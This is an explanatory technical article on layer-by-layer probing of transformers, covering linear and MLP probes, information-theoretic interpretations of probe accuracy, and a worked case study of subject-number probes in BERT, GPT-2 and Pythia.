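# Probe accuracy by layer as a sign of where a transformer makes information linearly or nonlinearly available

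## How a probe reads information from a layer

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of a text, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, from the vectors a language model computes as it processes that text. The model's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. Researchers train one probe per layer and plot the accuracies as a curve, which they often take to show where the model holds the property. If they also train a more flexible probe at each layer, the gap between the two curves gives some idea of the form in which the model holds it.

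Layer-by-layer probing goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers. It compared probes to thermometers because they take readings in many places at once without changing what they measure. In ResNet-50, a 2016 image model, probe error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block measured, with one tiny increase along the way. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces similar work in language research to two 2015 studies of word vectors.

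### Layers, vectors and three families of model

BERT, GPT-2 and Pythia are all transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each one. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, also known as a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both parts add their output to what is already there. If $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$ and $h_0$ for the starting vectors, then in the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which leaves out a rescaling step,

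$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

A representation is the vector for one token at one layer. Each layer adds its output to the previous layer's representation, so a representation can still contain information from an early layer that no later layer uses. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so both take the previous layer's representation, $h_{\ell-1}$, as input.

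The families differ in what they learned to predict, and an example shows why this matters for probing. In "the boy with the keys ____ the door", the missing verb must be "locks" rather than "lock" because it agrees with the singular subject, "boy". The plural "keys" is a distractor that stands closer to the verb. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) use this example in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, where they probed and edited representations of subject number in all three families.

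Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT to fill in blanks. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a mask token, and had the model predict the originals. BERT's attention runs in both directions, so its representation at the blank can draw on both "the boy with the keys" before it and "the door" after it. The smaller of the two main BERT models has 12 layers and vectors of 768 entries; the larger has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 entries.

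GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text to predict the next word from all the previous ones, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It is a larger version of GPT, in which a word cannot attend to later words. Pythia models have the same task and the same restriction. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) built them for research in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and trained every size on the same data in the same order. The 160-million-parameter model has the same number of layers and the same vector size as the smaller BERT. The 1.4-billion model has 24 layers and 2,048 entries per vector, and the 6.9-billion model has 32 layers and 4,096 entries.

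A next-word model needs no mask token because it predicts the verb from the vector at the last word before the gap, which is "keys" in the example. Before any layer has run, that vector is therefore the vector of the distractor. In BERT, the vector at the blank starts out identical in every sentence except for its position code, so a probe on it can do little better than guess. Anything a later probe finds there about "boy" must have arrived through attention. The vector at one position can gain a great deal of information about the sentence this way, although the layers cannot add to the total information across all positions.

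### From sentences to a curve

The procedure for making an accuracy curve is much the same across studies:

1. Choose a property with a fixed set of values. In the example this is the subject's number, singular or plural.
2. Collect sentences and label them. Canby and colleagues drew on a set of more than a million Wikipedia sentences. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, took 54,816 labelled words from an annotated English corpus.
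3. Run the frozen model on every sentence and store the vector at one chosen position after each layer. If the word of interest spans several tokens, someone has to decide which one stands for it; Li and Subramani use the last.
4. Divide the examples into a training set, a validation set and a test set. Li and Subramani use 70%, 10% and 20%.
5. For each layer, train a separate probe on the training vectors.
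6. Repeat this with different settings, such as the learning rate, and keep the probe that scores best on the validation set.
7. Score that probe on the test set, and plot the accuracy against the layer number.

For step 6, Canby and colleagues searched over MLP probes with one to three hidden layers and 64 to 1,024 units in each, choosing separately for every transformer layer and property. The probe used at layer 3 may therefore have a different shape from the one used at layer 9. This is a sensible way to get the best reading at each layer, but it means that a comparison of accuracy across layers may also be a comparison of different probes.

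In Belinkov's formal definition, probing performance depends on the model, the probe and the data used to train each, so changing any of these may change the curve of accuracy by layer.

### Linear and MLP probes

A linear probe predicts from a weighted sum of the vector's entries. For a representation $h_\ell$ with $d$ entries and a property with $c$ possible values,

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell + b),$$

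where $W$ is a $c \times d$ table of weights, $b$ is a list of $c$ offsets, and softmax turns the $c$ scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. With two labels this amounts to drawing one flat boundary through the space of vectors, with singular on one side and plural on the other.

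An MLP probe with one hidden layer puts a nonlinear step in between:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h_\ell + b_1) + b_2\big).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. That small change lets the probe bend its boundary. (The MLP probe has the same general form as the feed-forward part of a transformer layer, but it is a separate network that sits outside the model.)

The nonlinearity in an MLP probe lets it read information that is fully present in a vector but that a linear probe can only partly read. As an artificial example, suppose only two entries of the vector matter, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the subject is singular when they have the same sign and plural when their signs differ. The singular examples are at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and the plural ones are at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. No straight line separates the two pairs, so a linear probe classifies at most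 three of the four correctly. An MLP probe can classify all four with just two hidden units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h_1-h_2)$, because their sum is 2 for every singular example and 0 for every plural one.

The linear separability gap puts a number on this. Li and Subramani define it as nonlinear probe accuracy minus linear probe accuracy at the same layer:

$$\mathrm{gap}_\ell = A^{\mathrm{MLP}}_\ell - A^{\mathrm{linear}}_\ell.$$

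In the artificial case, the gap between the MLP probe's accuracy and the linear probe's is at least $1.00 - 0.75 = 0.25$. A gap near zero suggests that a flat boundary captures whatever the MLP probe can find. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found an average gap of under one percentage point for probes that identified which language a text was in.

The gap can also be negative. Li and Subramani say it usually falls between −0.3 and 0.3. This looks odd at first, since an MLP probe is the more flexible of the two, but flexibility on paper does not guarantee a good fit to limited data. With 768-entry vectors and two labels, a linear probe has 1,538 numbers to learn, while an MLP probe with 64 hidden units has 49,346. The fitting methods may differ too. Li and Subramani train their MLP probe step by step on cross-entropy but solve for the linear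 one directly, by ridge regression:

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training vectors, $Y$ holds the labels, $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights, and $W$ here has one column per label. Some part of any gap may then come from the training method and not from the shape of the boundary.

The similarly named "probe gap" in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) is also an MLP accuracy minus a linear one, but both accuracies depend on whether the model's own output matrix ranks the right word first. A property could be perfectly linear in the vector and still show a large probe gap if it lies along directions that the output matrix does not turn into the right word.

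The choice between a simple and a complex probe depends on what a researcher wants to know. Iyyer's lecture slides *Probing pretrained models* (2023) give the usual argument for each. Simple probes find information that is easy to access, while complex probes allow for the possibility that a model encodes useful properties nonlinearly.

### Validation accuracy and validation probes

"Validation" has two meanings in this literature. One is in "validation accuracy", a probe's score on the held-out examples that researchers use to choose its settings. Some studies report this score instead of test accuracy. It tends to be slightly too high, because researchers choose the settings that happened to do well on those examples.

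Researchers use a validation probe to check whether an intervention worked. Suppose someone edits the vector at the blank to make it encode a plural subject. Many editing methods use a probe, called the interventional probe, to choose which direction to move the vector. Checking the edit with the same probe would be circular, so Canby and colleagues train a second, independent probe and apply it to the edited vector. They use 40% of their sentences for the interventional probes, another 40% for the validation probes, and the remaining 20% for testing. They also balance the validation probes' training data so that the subject's number and the distractor's number are independent. Otherwise, a probe for the number of "boy" might partly rely on the number of "keys".

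Canby and colleagues use both meanings of "validation" in one sentence when they explain that they pick the validation probe with the highest validation-set accuracy. Their plot of validation probe accuracy by layer is an accuracy curve of the kind described above. It shows the probes' accuracy on unedited vectors, though they later use the same probes to check the edits.

### What counts as a high score

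Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8% and asks whether that is high or low. The first thing to check is how common each label is. The majority baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, without using the model.

In Canby and colleagues' test sentences, 69.8% of subjects and 81.5% of distractors are singular, so always guessing "singular" would give those accuracies. In the final layer, the study's probes reach 97.3% for the subject's number and 94.4% for the distractor's. Although these scores are close, the subject probe makes about 91% fewer errors than constant guessing, and the distractor probe about 70% fewer.

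Accuracy also hides failures on rare labels. In Li and Subramani's data, comparative and superlative forms such as "taller" and "tallest" make up 0.7% and 0.5% of the examples. A probe could get all of them wrong and lose only about 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. Li and Subramani therefore also report macro F1, a score that gives each label equal weight.

### Three readings of a high point

Suppose a probe for subject number reaches 97% accuracy at some layer of BERT. Researchers have interpreted results like this in at least three ways: the layer contains the information, the information is easy to extract, or the model uses it. Belinkov complains that this work often uses words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them precisely, so it is not always clear which interpretation an author means.

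High accuracy is the most direct evidence that a layer's vectors contain information about a property. If a probe predicts the subject's number correctly on sentences it was not trained on, far more often than the majority baseline, then the vectors contain something that correlates with subject number. It remains unclear how much the probe itself contributed to this accuracy, since it may have memorised particular words or learned a cue that merely correlates with the property. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that the property is absent because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the probe may not be expressive enough to find it.

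Showing that a property is easy to extract requires a comparison. A linear probe with 97% accuracy is better evidence than an MLP probe with the same accuracy, and a small linear separability gap adds support. But these results only show how easily a probe can extract the property. The model's later layers have their own nonlinear parts, so they may still be able to use a property that a linear probe can't extract.

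A probe's accuracy alone can't show that the model uses the information, because the probe is trained separately and can find information that the model ignores. BERT prefers the correct verb form in 98.62% of Canby and colleagues' test sentences, and the correct form doesn't depend on the number of a distractor such as "keys". Yet probes recover the distractor's number from the same vectors BERT uses to predict the verb, with an accuracy only three points below that for the subject. That accuracy would be the same whether the model used the distractor's number for something else, was slightly misled by it, or didn't use it at all. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to edit the representation and see whether the verb changes.

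## What theory says a layer's accuracy can mean

Each layer of a transformer computes its output from the previous layer's output and a fixed set of weights, so it can't add new information about the sentence. A rise in probe accuracy from layer to layer therefore can't mean that the model is literally gaining information about the property.

### The data processing inequality

Mutual information measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a property $Y$ and a representation $R$,

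$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the property, or the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the representation, and $H(Y \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are in bits. In Canby and colleagues' test sentences, 69.8% of subjects are singular, so the entropy of subject number is

$$-0.698\log_2 0.698 - 0.302\log_2 0.302 \approx 0.88 \text{ bits}.$$

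No representation of these sentences can contain more than 0.88 bits about subject number, however large the model.

The data processing inequality is the rule that computing on data can't increase its mutual information with anything else. Let $S$ be the sentence and $R_\ell$ the vectors at all positions after layer $\ell$. Each $R_\ell$ depends only on the one before it, so

$$I(Y;S) \ge I(Y;R_1) \ge I(Y;R_2) \ge \dots \ge I(Y;R_L).$$

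Alain and Bengio started from this inequality when they proposed linear probes for image classifiers. They compare a photograph of a lion with the image file written out as rows of digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time to escape.

The inequality applies to all positions taken together, so attention can still move information into a single position, such as a masked one in BERT's input. If probe accuracy at one position rises across layers, the information may have arrived from other positions, or it may have already been there and become easier for the probe to read.

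### The case for the strongest possible probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took the inequality to an awkward conclusion. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss can't fall below $H(Y \mid R)$, so every probe gives a lower bound:

$$I(Y;R) \ge H(Y) - \text{cross-entropy of the probe}.$$

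A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view researchers should always use the best probe they can train, even if it isn't linear. Other researchers had worried that a powerful probe might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the vectors encode. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the two are the same in terms of information.

They then assume that BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors. If so, one could in principle run BERT backwards and recover the sentence, which gives

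$$I(Y;S) \ge I(Y;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(Y;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(Y;S).$$

The first and last terms in the chain of inequalities are equal, so the terms between them must be equal too. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about any property as the sentence does. The same holds for the earlier layers, which lie between the sentence and the final layer in the chain. A perfect probe with access to all positions would have the same accuracy at every layer, and that accuracy would depend on the language and the property, not on BERT.

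*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers with GPT-2's left-to-right attention almost surely give different prompts different vectors at the last position. "Almost surely" means that the exceptions have probability zero when the weights start out random, and that ordinary training doesn't lead to them. The researchers also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same vector at any layer of any model they tested, including GPT-2. Their recovery algorithm rebuilt 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from the vectors of the smallest GPT-2 without an error, in 28 seconds on average. The algorithm had the vectors at every position and could run the model to check each guess. The proof doesn't cover BERT, whose attention runs in both directions.

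This helps to decide between the two explanations that Barez and colleagues give for a low score, missing information and a probe that is too simple. In GPT-2, if the words up to some position determine a property, the vector there contains that information once attention has run, so a low score must come from the probe or its training data. The vector contains nothing about later words beyond what the earlier ones suggest. But two vectors can differ and still be very close. In Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model of the same general type, Nikolaou and colleagues found a smallest distance of 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) treats recovery in GPT-2 as a computational problem with a single correct answer that is difficult to find efficiently.

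### Replies to the argument

Pimentel and colleagues' experiments show that real probes fall well short of the perfect one. They trained MLP probes for part of speech on a multilingual BERT in eleven languages, and compared them with probes on fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's vectors identify the word, so in theory they can't contain less information about its part of speech than the fixed vectors do. But in Turkish the estimate for BERT was 0.13 bits lower than for fastText, and BERT's estimate was higher in only five of the eleven languages. The researchers attributed this to limited training data, and concluded that the field should try to define "ease of extraction" more rigorously.

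Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the mathematics but reject the goal of measuring mutual information. A code that gives every sentence its own whole number has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's vectors do. In their view, BERT's vectors are still more useful, because BERT has already made the property more accessible.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) revised the theory they had helped develop in 2020. The earlier result holds only for a probe that matches the true distribution of the data, which in general takes unlimited examples. The new framework instead measures how much information a learner could extract after seeing a given number of examples. This quantity can rise when a model processes the data. It can also be negative, because a learner with few examples may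 do worse with a representation than without one.

None of this refutes the 2020 theorem, but it does suggest that an accuracy curve reflects how much computation the probe still has to do at each layer, rather than mutual information, which would be the same at every layer.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied a measure that depends on the reader. They start by fixing a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that any member of the set can reach:

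$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\big],$$

where $f[R](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the correct label. Usable information is the reduction from the best guess without the representation, written $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, $\mathcal{V}$-information equals ordinary mutual information. For smaller sets, the data processing inequality no longer holds, so processing can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as its decrypted version, but a reader who can't break the cipher gets almost nothing from it until it is decrypted.

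Mutual information can't rise from layer 3 to layer 4, because an unrestricted probe at layer 3 could compute layer 4's output. A linear probe can't compute nonlinear steps, so if layer 4 performs one that the probe needed, the information usable by linear probes rises even though the total stays the same or falls.

Usable information about one thing can also fall with depth while usable information about another rises. In ResNet-50, for example, Alain and Bengio found that linear probes identified the object in the image increasingly well towards the end of the network. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well a linear decoder could rebuild the patch of input that a layer had just processed. In ResNet-50 and six of the eight other networks, the decoder recovered nearly all of the variance at the first layer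 with filters wider than one pixel, but only 10% to 40% at the last such layer.

A probe's cross-entropy on held-out examples estimates $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$. Accuracy is coarser, because it depends only on whether the correct label got the highest probability. Xu and colleagues bound the error of the cross-entropy estimate. The bound typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, and it is looser for more complex sets of predictors. Unlike usable information, the related measure of description length takes into account how many examples a probe needs to learn from.

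### Subtracting what the input embedding already offers

A token's starting vector, or input embedding, already contains a lot of information about some properties. Most English words have one usual part of speech, for example, so a probe can do well on the embedding alone. Researchers commonly correct for this by subtracting the embedding's score from the layer's score, but Hewitt and colleagues point out a flaw. Suppose a layer encoded part of speech only for ambiguous words, where context is needed. Because these words are rare, the layer would score below the embedding, and the subtraction would give a negative number even though the layer encoded information that the embedding lacks.

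Their alternative, conditional probing, gives the embedding $B$ to both probes. One sees $B$ joined to the layer's vector $h_\ell$, and the other sees $B$ joined to a vector of zeros:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; h_\ell]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; \mathbf{0}]).$$

When performance is negative cross-entropy, the difference estimates the conditional usable information $I_{\mathcal{V}}(h_\ell \to Y \mid B)$, which is the information the layer adds for a probe that already has the embedding. This measure does not penalize a layer for dropping information that the embedding supplies.

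Conditional probing changed the shape of some curves. Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on ELMo, an older model with two context-sensitive layers on top of its embeddings. With plain subtraction, part-of-speech information fell from 0.20 bits in the first of these layers to 0.16 in the second, but with conditional probing it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, plain subtraction showed part-of-speech information fading in the later layers, but most of what faded was information the embedding already had. Conditional probing did not change the trend for named entities or sentiment.

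For the example sentence, the correction should matter more in GPT-2 than in BERT, because GPT-2's embedding of "keys" already contains the distractor's number, while BERT's embedding at the blank contains almost no information to subtract.

### A worked example: exclusive-or

In a variant of the earlier artificial example, the two entries, $h_1$ and $h_2$, are each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. The label is 1 when the entries differ and 0 when they match, a rule known as exclusive-or.

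A linear probe with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and offset $b$ has its lowest loss when all three are zero. From there, raising $w_1$ slightly increases the predicted probability of label 1 at $(1,0)$, which is right, and by the same amount at $(1,1)$, which is wrong, so the two effects cancel. Changes to $w_2$ and $b$ cancel in the same way. The loss is convex, so if no small change lowers it, no larger change will either. The best linear probe gives each label a probability of 50% on every input. Its loss is 1 bit, its usable information is 0 bits, and its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

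A line drawn by hand could classify three of the four combinations correctly, but minimising cross-entropy on balanced data doesn't produce that line, because its confident error on the fourth would add more loss than the three correct predictions remove. Real samples are never perfectly balanced. If one combination is slightly rarer than the rest, the trained probe gets three of the four right, and if it is slightly more common, the probe gets only one right. The predicted probabilities stay close to 50% in both cases, so usable information hardly changes even though accuracy varies widely.

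An MLP probe can compute exclusive-or with two hidden units, so it reaches 100% accuracy and 1 bit. Now let the model itself have a layer that does the same computation:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - h_1).$$

This leaves $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ unchanged and sends both $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ to $(0,0)$. The sum $u_1 + u_2$ now equals the label, so a linear probe can recover the label with a threshold of one half.

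| | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| MLP probe accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Information about the label usable by linear probes | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Total information about the label | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Total information about the two original entries | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |

The layer lost half a bit of information about its input by merging $(0,0)$ with $(1,1)$, but the linear probe's accuracy doubled. A transformer layer could avoid this loss because it adds its output to the old vector, so it could put $u_1$ and $u_2$ in unused entries.

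A layer can raise probe accuracy without being trained. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits. The probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% through the random layers, with the biggest drop at the first ReLU.

### Four combinations of linear and MLP accuracy

The example helps in reading the two curves together, where "high" means well above the majority baseline.

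If the linear probe scores low and the MLP probe scores high, the layer is like the one before the exclusive-or step. Its vector determines the property, but a linear boundary can't separate the property's values. The model may encode the property in a nonlinear form that later layers use, or it may hold only the inputs needed to compute the property, here $h_1$ and $h_2$, which the probe then combines. Probe accuracy can't distinguish these two cases.

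If linear and nonlinear probes both score high at a layer, the property is linearly available there. An earlier layer or the embedding may have introduced it, so the scores don't show that this layer did. The linear probe may also be relying on a direction along which the vectors barely vary.

When both probes score low, the property may be missing from the vector. For example, BERT's vector at the blank contains no information about subject number before any attention has run. The property may also be present in a form that neither probe can learn from the available examples, as with the encrypted message.

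A high linear score with a low MLP score should not occur in theory. Since $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, an MLP probe with enough hidden units can reproduce any linear probe, and Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging a set of predictors never raises its minimum loss. When this pattern appears, the MLP probe probably overfit, had poor settings or had too little training data. The same problems probably explain the clearly negative linear separability gaps in Li and Subramani's data. Small negative gaps can also arise because accuracy and cross-entropy don't always rank probes in the same order.

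### Why the last layer should be linear, and for what

Alain and Bengio reasoned that linear accuracy should be high at the end of an image classifier because the network's last step is itself linear. That step multiplies the final vector by a table of weights and picks the class with the highest score. Training can succeed only if this step works, so the loss pushes the last layer towards linear separability. Any separability in the middle layers arises, in their words, "only as a by-product".

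The argument carries over to GPT-2. Apart from a rescaling step, GPT-2 scores each possible next word by multiplying the final vector $h_L$ by that word's output weights. Its preference between two verb forms is

$$\mathrm{score}(\text{locks}) - \mathrm{score}(\text{lock}) = (w_{\text{locks}} - w_{\text{lock}}) \cdot h_L,$$

which has the form of a linear probe. If GPT-2 reliably picks the right form, then a flat boundary must separate the sentences that need "locks" from those that need "lock". BERT is slightly different, because its prediction head has one more nonlinear step before the output weights. Strictly, the argument applies to the vectors inside the head and not to the last layer that researchers usually probe.

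Only the model's own output has to be separable, and subject number is not quite the same as that output. The boundary between "locks" and "lock" can differ from the one between "is" and "are". A model could get every verb right by using a separate direction for each pair, and a single linear probe for subject number across all verbs might then do poorly. Sharing one direction would be more efficient, but the argument doesn't require it.

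The argument gives no prediction for properties that don't affect the next word, so whether they are encoded linearly has to be measured. One such property is the distractor's number, which doesn't affect the correct verb form, though probes can still read it from the final layer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites earlier probing results, including the recovery of syntactic parse trees, as evidence that a model's vectors contain information beyond its next-word predictions.

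Theory also leaves open how linearly the middle layers encode information. Canby and colleagues suggest that these layers may be less linear than the last one, because their vectors still pass through many nonlinear steps before the model must produce a word. This is a conjecture, and not all of their results support it. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) proposes that a probe should have the same architecture as the component that takes the vector as input. For GPT-2's final layer, that component is the output matrix, so a linear probe is a close match. In the middle of the model, the next components are attention and a feed-forward network, so a linear probe may miss information that they can use.

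## Subject number in BERT, GPT-2 and Pythia, layer by layer

Canby and colleagues trained linear and MLP probes for the grammatical number of the subject and of the distractor at each layer of BERT, GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia (160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters). The paper's earliest versions covered only BERT's last layer. A February 2025 version added BERT's other layers, and the version published in December 2025 covered all five models.

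The accuracy curves are a by-product of this work. The researchers wanted a probe that could reliably evaluate edits to the model's vectors, and they write that they were not trying to measure how well a model encodes a property. They therefore followed Pimentel and colleagues' advice and used the strongest probe they could train.

### The sentences

The sentences come from a Wikipedia corpus that Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg built in 2016. Canby and colleagues kept only those where BERT's vocabulary contains both forms of the verb, since BERT has to choose between them at a single blank. Within each 40% training portion, they set aside 5% for choosing settings. The test set has about 305,000 sentences (the counts are rounded, so the rows don't add up exactly):

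| | No distractor | Singular distractor | Plural distractor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject | 176,000 | 31,000 | 5,000 | 213,000 |
| Plural subject | 78,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 92,000 |

The study counts a noun as a distractor only if it comes right before the verb and is the object of a preposition. About 83% of the sentences have no distractor, so the distractor probes had roughly a sixth as many training examples as the subject probes. This may explain some of the difference between their scores.

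The grammatical numbers of the subject and the distractor are correlated. When there is a distractor, it is plural after about 14% of singular subjects and about 29% of plural ones. To balance the training data for each validation probe, Canby and colleagues took the largest subset in which the two were uncorrelated and the probed property kept its original share of singulars and plurals. With the test counts, balancing for a subject probe would mean dropping about 5,000 of the 31,000 sentences with two singular nouns and about half of the 4,000 with two plural nouns. Plural distractors would then follow about 16% of subjects of either number.

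### The search for the best probe

The search over MLP probes covered 36 combinations of depth, layer size and learning rate. Each probe went through the training data eight times. A linear probe has no hidden layers to vary, so its search in the February version covered only four learning rates. An MLP probe had the best validation accuracy for every combination of model, layer and property.

Canby and colleagues publish most of their accuracies by layer only as plotted curves. They state no exact scores for GPT-2 or the two larger Pythia models, so although the MLP probes lead in those models, the exact size of the linear separability gap is not reported.

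### Accuracy against the majority baseline

In the February version, the validation probes at BERT's last layer reach 99.4% for the subject's number and 88.4% for the distractor's, a gap of eleven points. At every earlier layer, they reach at least 89.7% and 87.3%, respectively. At the last layer of Pythia-160M, the corresponding figures are 97.3% and 94.4%.

The majority baselines are 69.8% for the subject and 81.5% for the distractor. The share of the distance from baseline to perfect that a probe covers, which equals its reduction in errors compared with constant guessing, is

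$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

Canby and colleagues don't report this share. The last column below is a separate calculation from their accuracies and label counts.

| Model and layer | Property | Accuracy | Baseline | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, last layer | Subject | 99.4% | 69.8% | 98% |
| BERT, earlier layers | Subject | at least 89.7% | 69.8% | at least 66% |
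| BERT, last layer | Distractor | 88.4% | 81.5% | 37% |
| BERT, earlier layers | Distractor | at least 87.3% | 81.5% | at least 31% |
| Pythia-160M, last layer | Subject | 97.3% | 69.8% | 91% |
| Pythia-160M, last layer | Distractor | 94.4% | 81.5% | 70% |

The calculation assumes that the sentences used to measure each accuracy have the same proportions of singular and plural as the test set. This assumption matters most for the distractor. If half of the distractors had been plural, the baseline would be 50%, and an accuracy of 87.3% would be about 75% of the way from the baseline to 100%, instead of 31%.

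Given the test set's proportions, a probe can recover the subject's number almost completely from BERT's vector at the blank by the last layer, but it recovers much less about the distractor's number. This is what one would expect if BERT mainly moves the information needed to choose the verb into that vector. But the distractor probes also had less training data, which could explain the difference too, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

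Pythia-160M scores lower than BERT for the subject and higher for the distractor, which may be due to the position of the vector. Canby and colleagues don't say which position they use in GPT-2 and Pythia in place of BERT's mask token. If it is the last word before the verb, the vector starts out with the distractor's number, unlike BERT's vector at the blank.

### How far to trust small differences between layers

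One of the earlier versions reports a second MLP probe at the same layer, which provides a check on the BERT figures. The researchers trained this interventional probe on a different 40% of the sentences. It scored 99.5% for the subject, nearly the same as the validation probe, but 90.8% for the distractor, 2.4 points higher.

That difference is more than twice the 1.1-point gap between BERT's distractor score at the last layer and its lowest score at the earlier layers. It is also too large to be explained by the choice of test sentences, because with about 50,000 distractors the standard error of an 88% accuracy is only about 0.14 points. A more likely cause is that the validation probe's training data was balanced, which leaves fewer sentences and removes a correlation that the test sentences still have. Whatever the cause, the accuracies of two probes on identical vectors differed by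 more than two points, so a one-point rise from layer to layer is weak evidence that the model's vectors have changed.

The subject scores vary more. They could rise by up to 9.7 points between BERT's weakest earlier layer and its last layer, and a difference that large would be hard to attribute to the probe alone.

### What a probe could score by reading the nearest noun

A probe could get a high subject score even if the model hasn't worked out which noun is the subject. Suppose a vector contained only whether the nearest noun before the verb is singular or plural. That noun is probably the subject in most of the 254,000 test sentences without a distractor, and in another 35,000 the distractor has the same number as the subject. A probe that always reported the nearest noun's number could therefore be right in up to 289,000 of the 305,000 sentences, or about 95%. The true figure would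 be somewhat lower, because other kinds of phrase can also put a noun between the subject and the verb.

A probe using this shortcut could reach the minimum of 89.7% for BERT's earlier layers, but not the 99.4% at the last layer. A score of 99.4% allows about 1,800 errors, while subject and distractor disagree in about 15,000 sentences, so the probe must get at least 88% of those right. At Pythia-160M's last layer, 97.3% allows about 8,200 errors. If its test sentences are the same, the probe could reach that score while being wrong in more than half of the sentences where the nouns disagree. A separate accuracy for those sentences, like "the boy with the keys", would show at which layer the probe predicts the subject's number rather than the nearest noun's.

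### Readable at every layer, but computed where?

In BERT, probes recover both numbers with above-baseline accuracy at every layer, and the margin for the subject's number is about 20 points or more. Attention must therefore carry a good deal of information to the blank in the early layers. The curve is otherwise weak evidence of where BERT computes the subject's number, because the information can persist through layers that don't use it.

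*Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) describes a method that searches for the part of a model that computes a chosen variable. The study applied it in GPT-2 to the number of a noun that was not the subject, at that noun's own position. Probe accuracy reached its ceiling after the first MLP and stayed there until the late layers. The study placed the computation in that first MLP for GPT-2 Small, and in the second for GPT-2 Medium. The flat part of the accuracy curve alone would not have shown which of the middle layers, if any, was more likely to compute the number.

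The model then has to move information about the subject's number from the noun to the position where it predicts the verb. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed this step in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B with pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They replaced the activity of individual components with its average to see whether the preference for the correct verb disappeared, and swapped activity between the two phrases in a pair to see whether the preference switched. In the fully trained Pythia-1B, 18 neurons and a single attention head account for most of the effect.

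That head took on this role during training. At an early stage, two other heads moved the number information, and the model already chose the right verb in 99.0% of pairs, compared with 94.8% at the end. A probe at the prediction position detects the number after a head has moved it there, so a sharp rise in accuracy at some layer may mark the arrival of information that the model computed several layers earlier at the subject's position.

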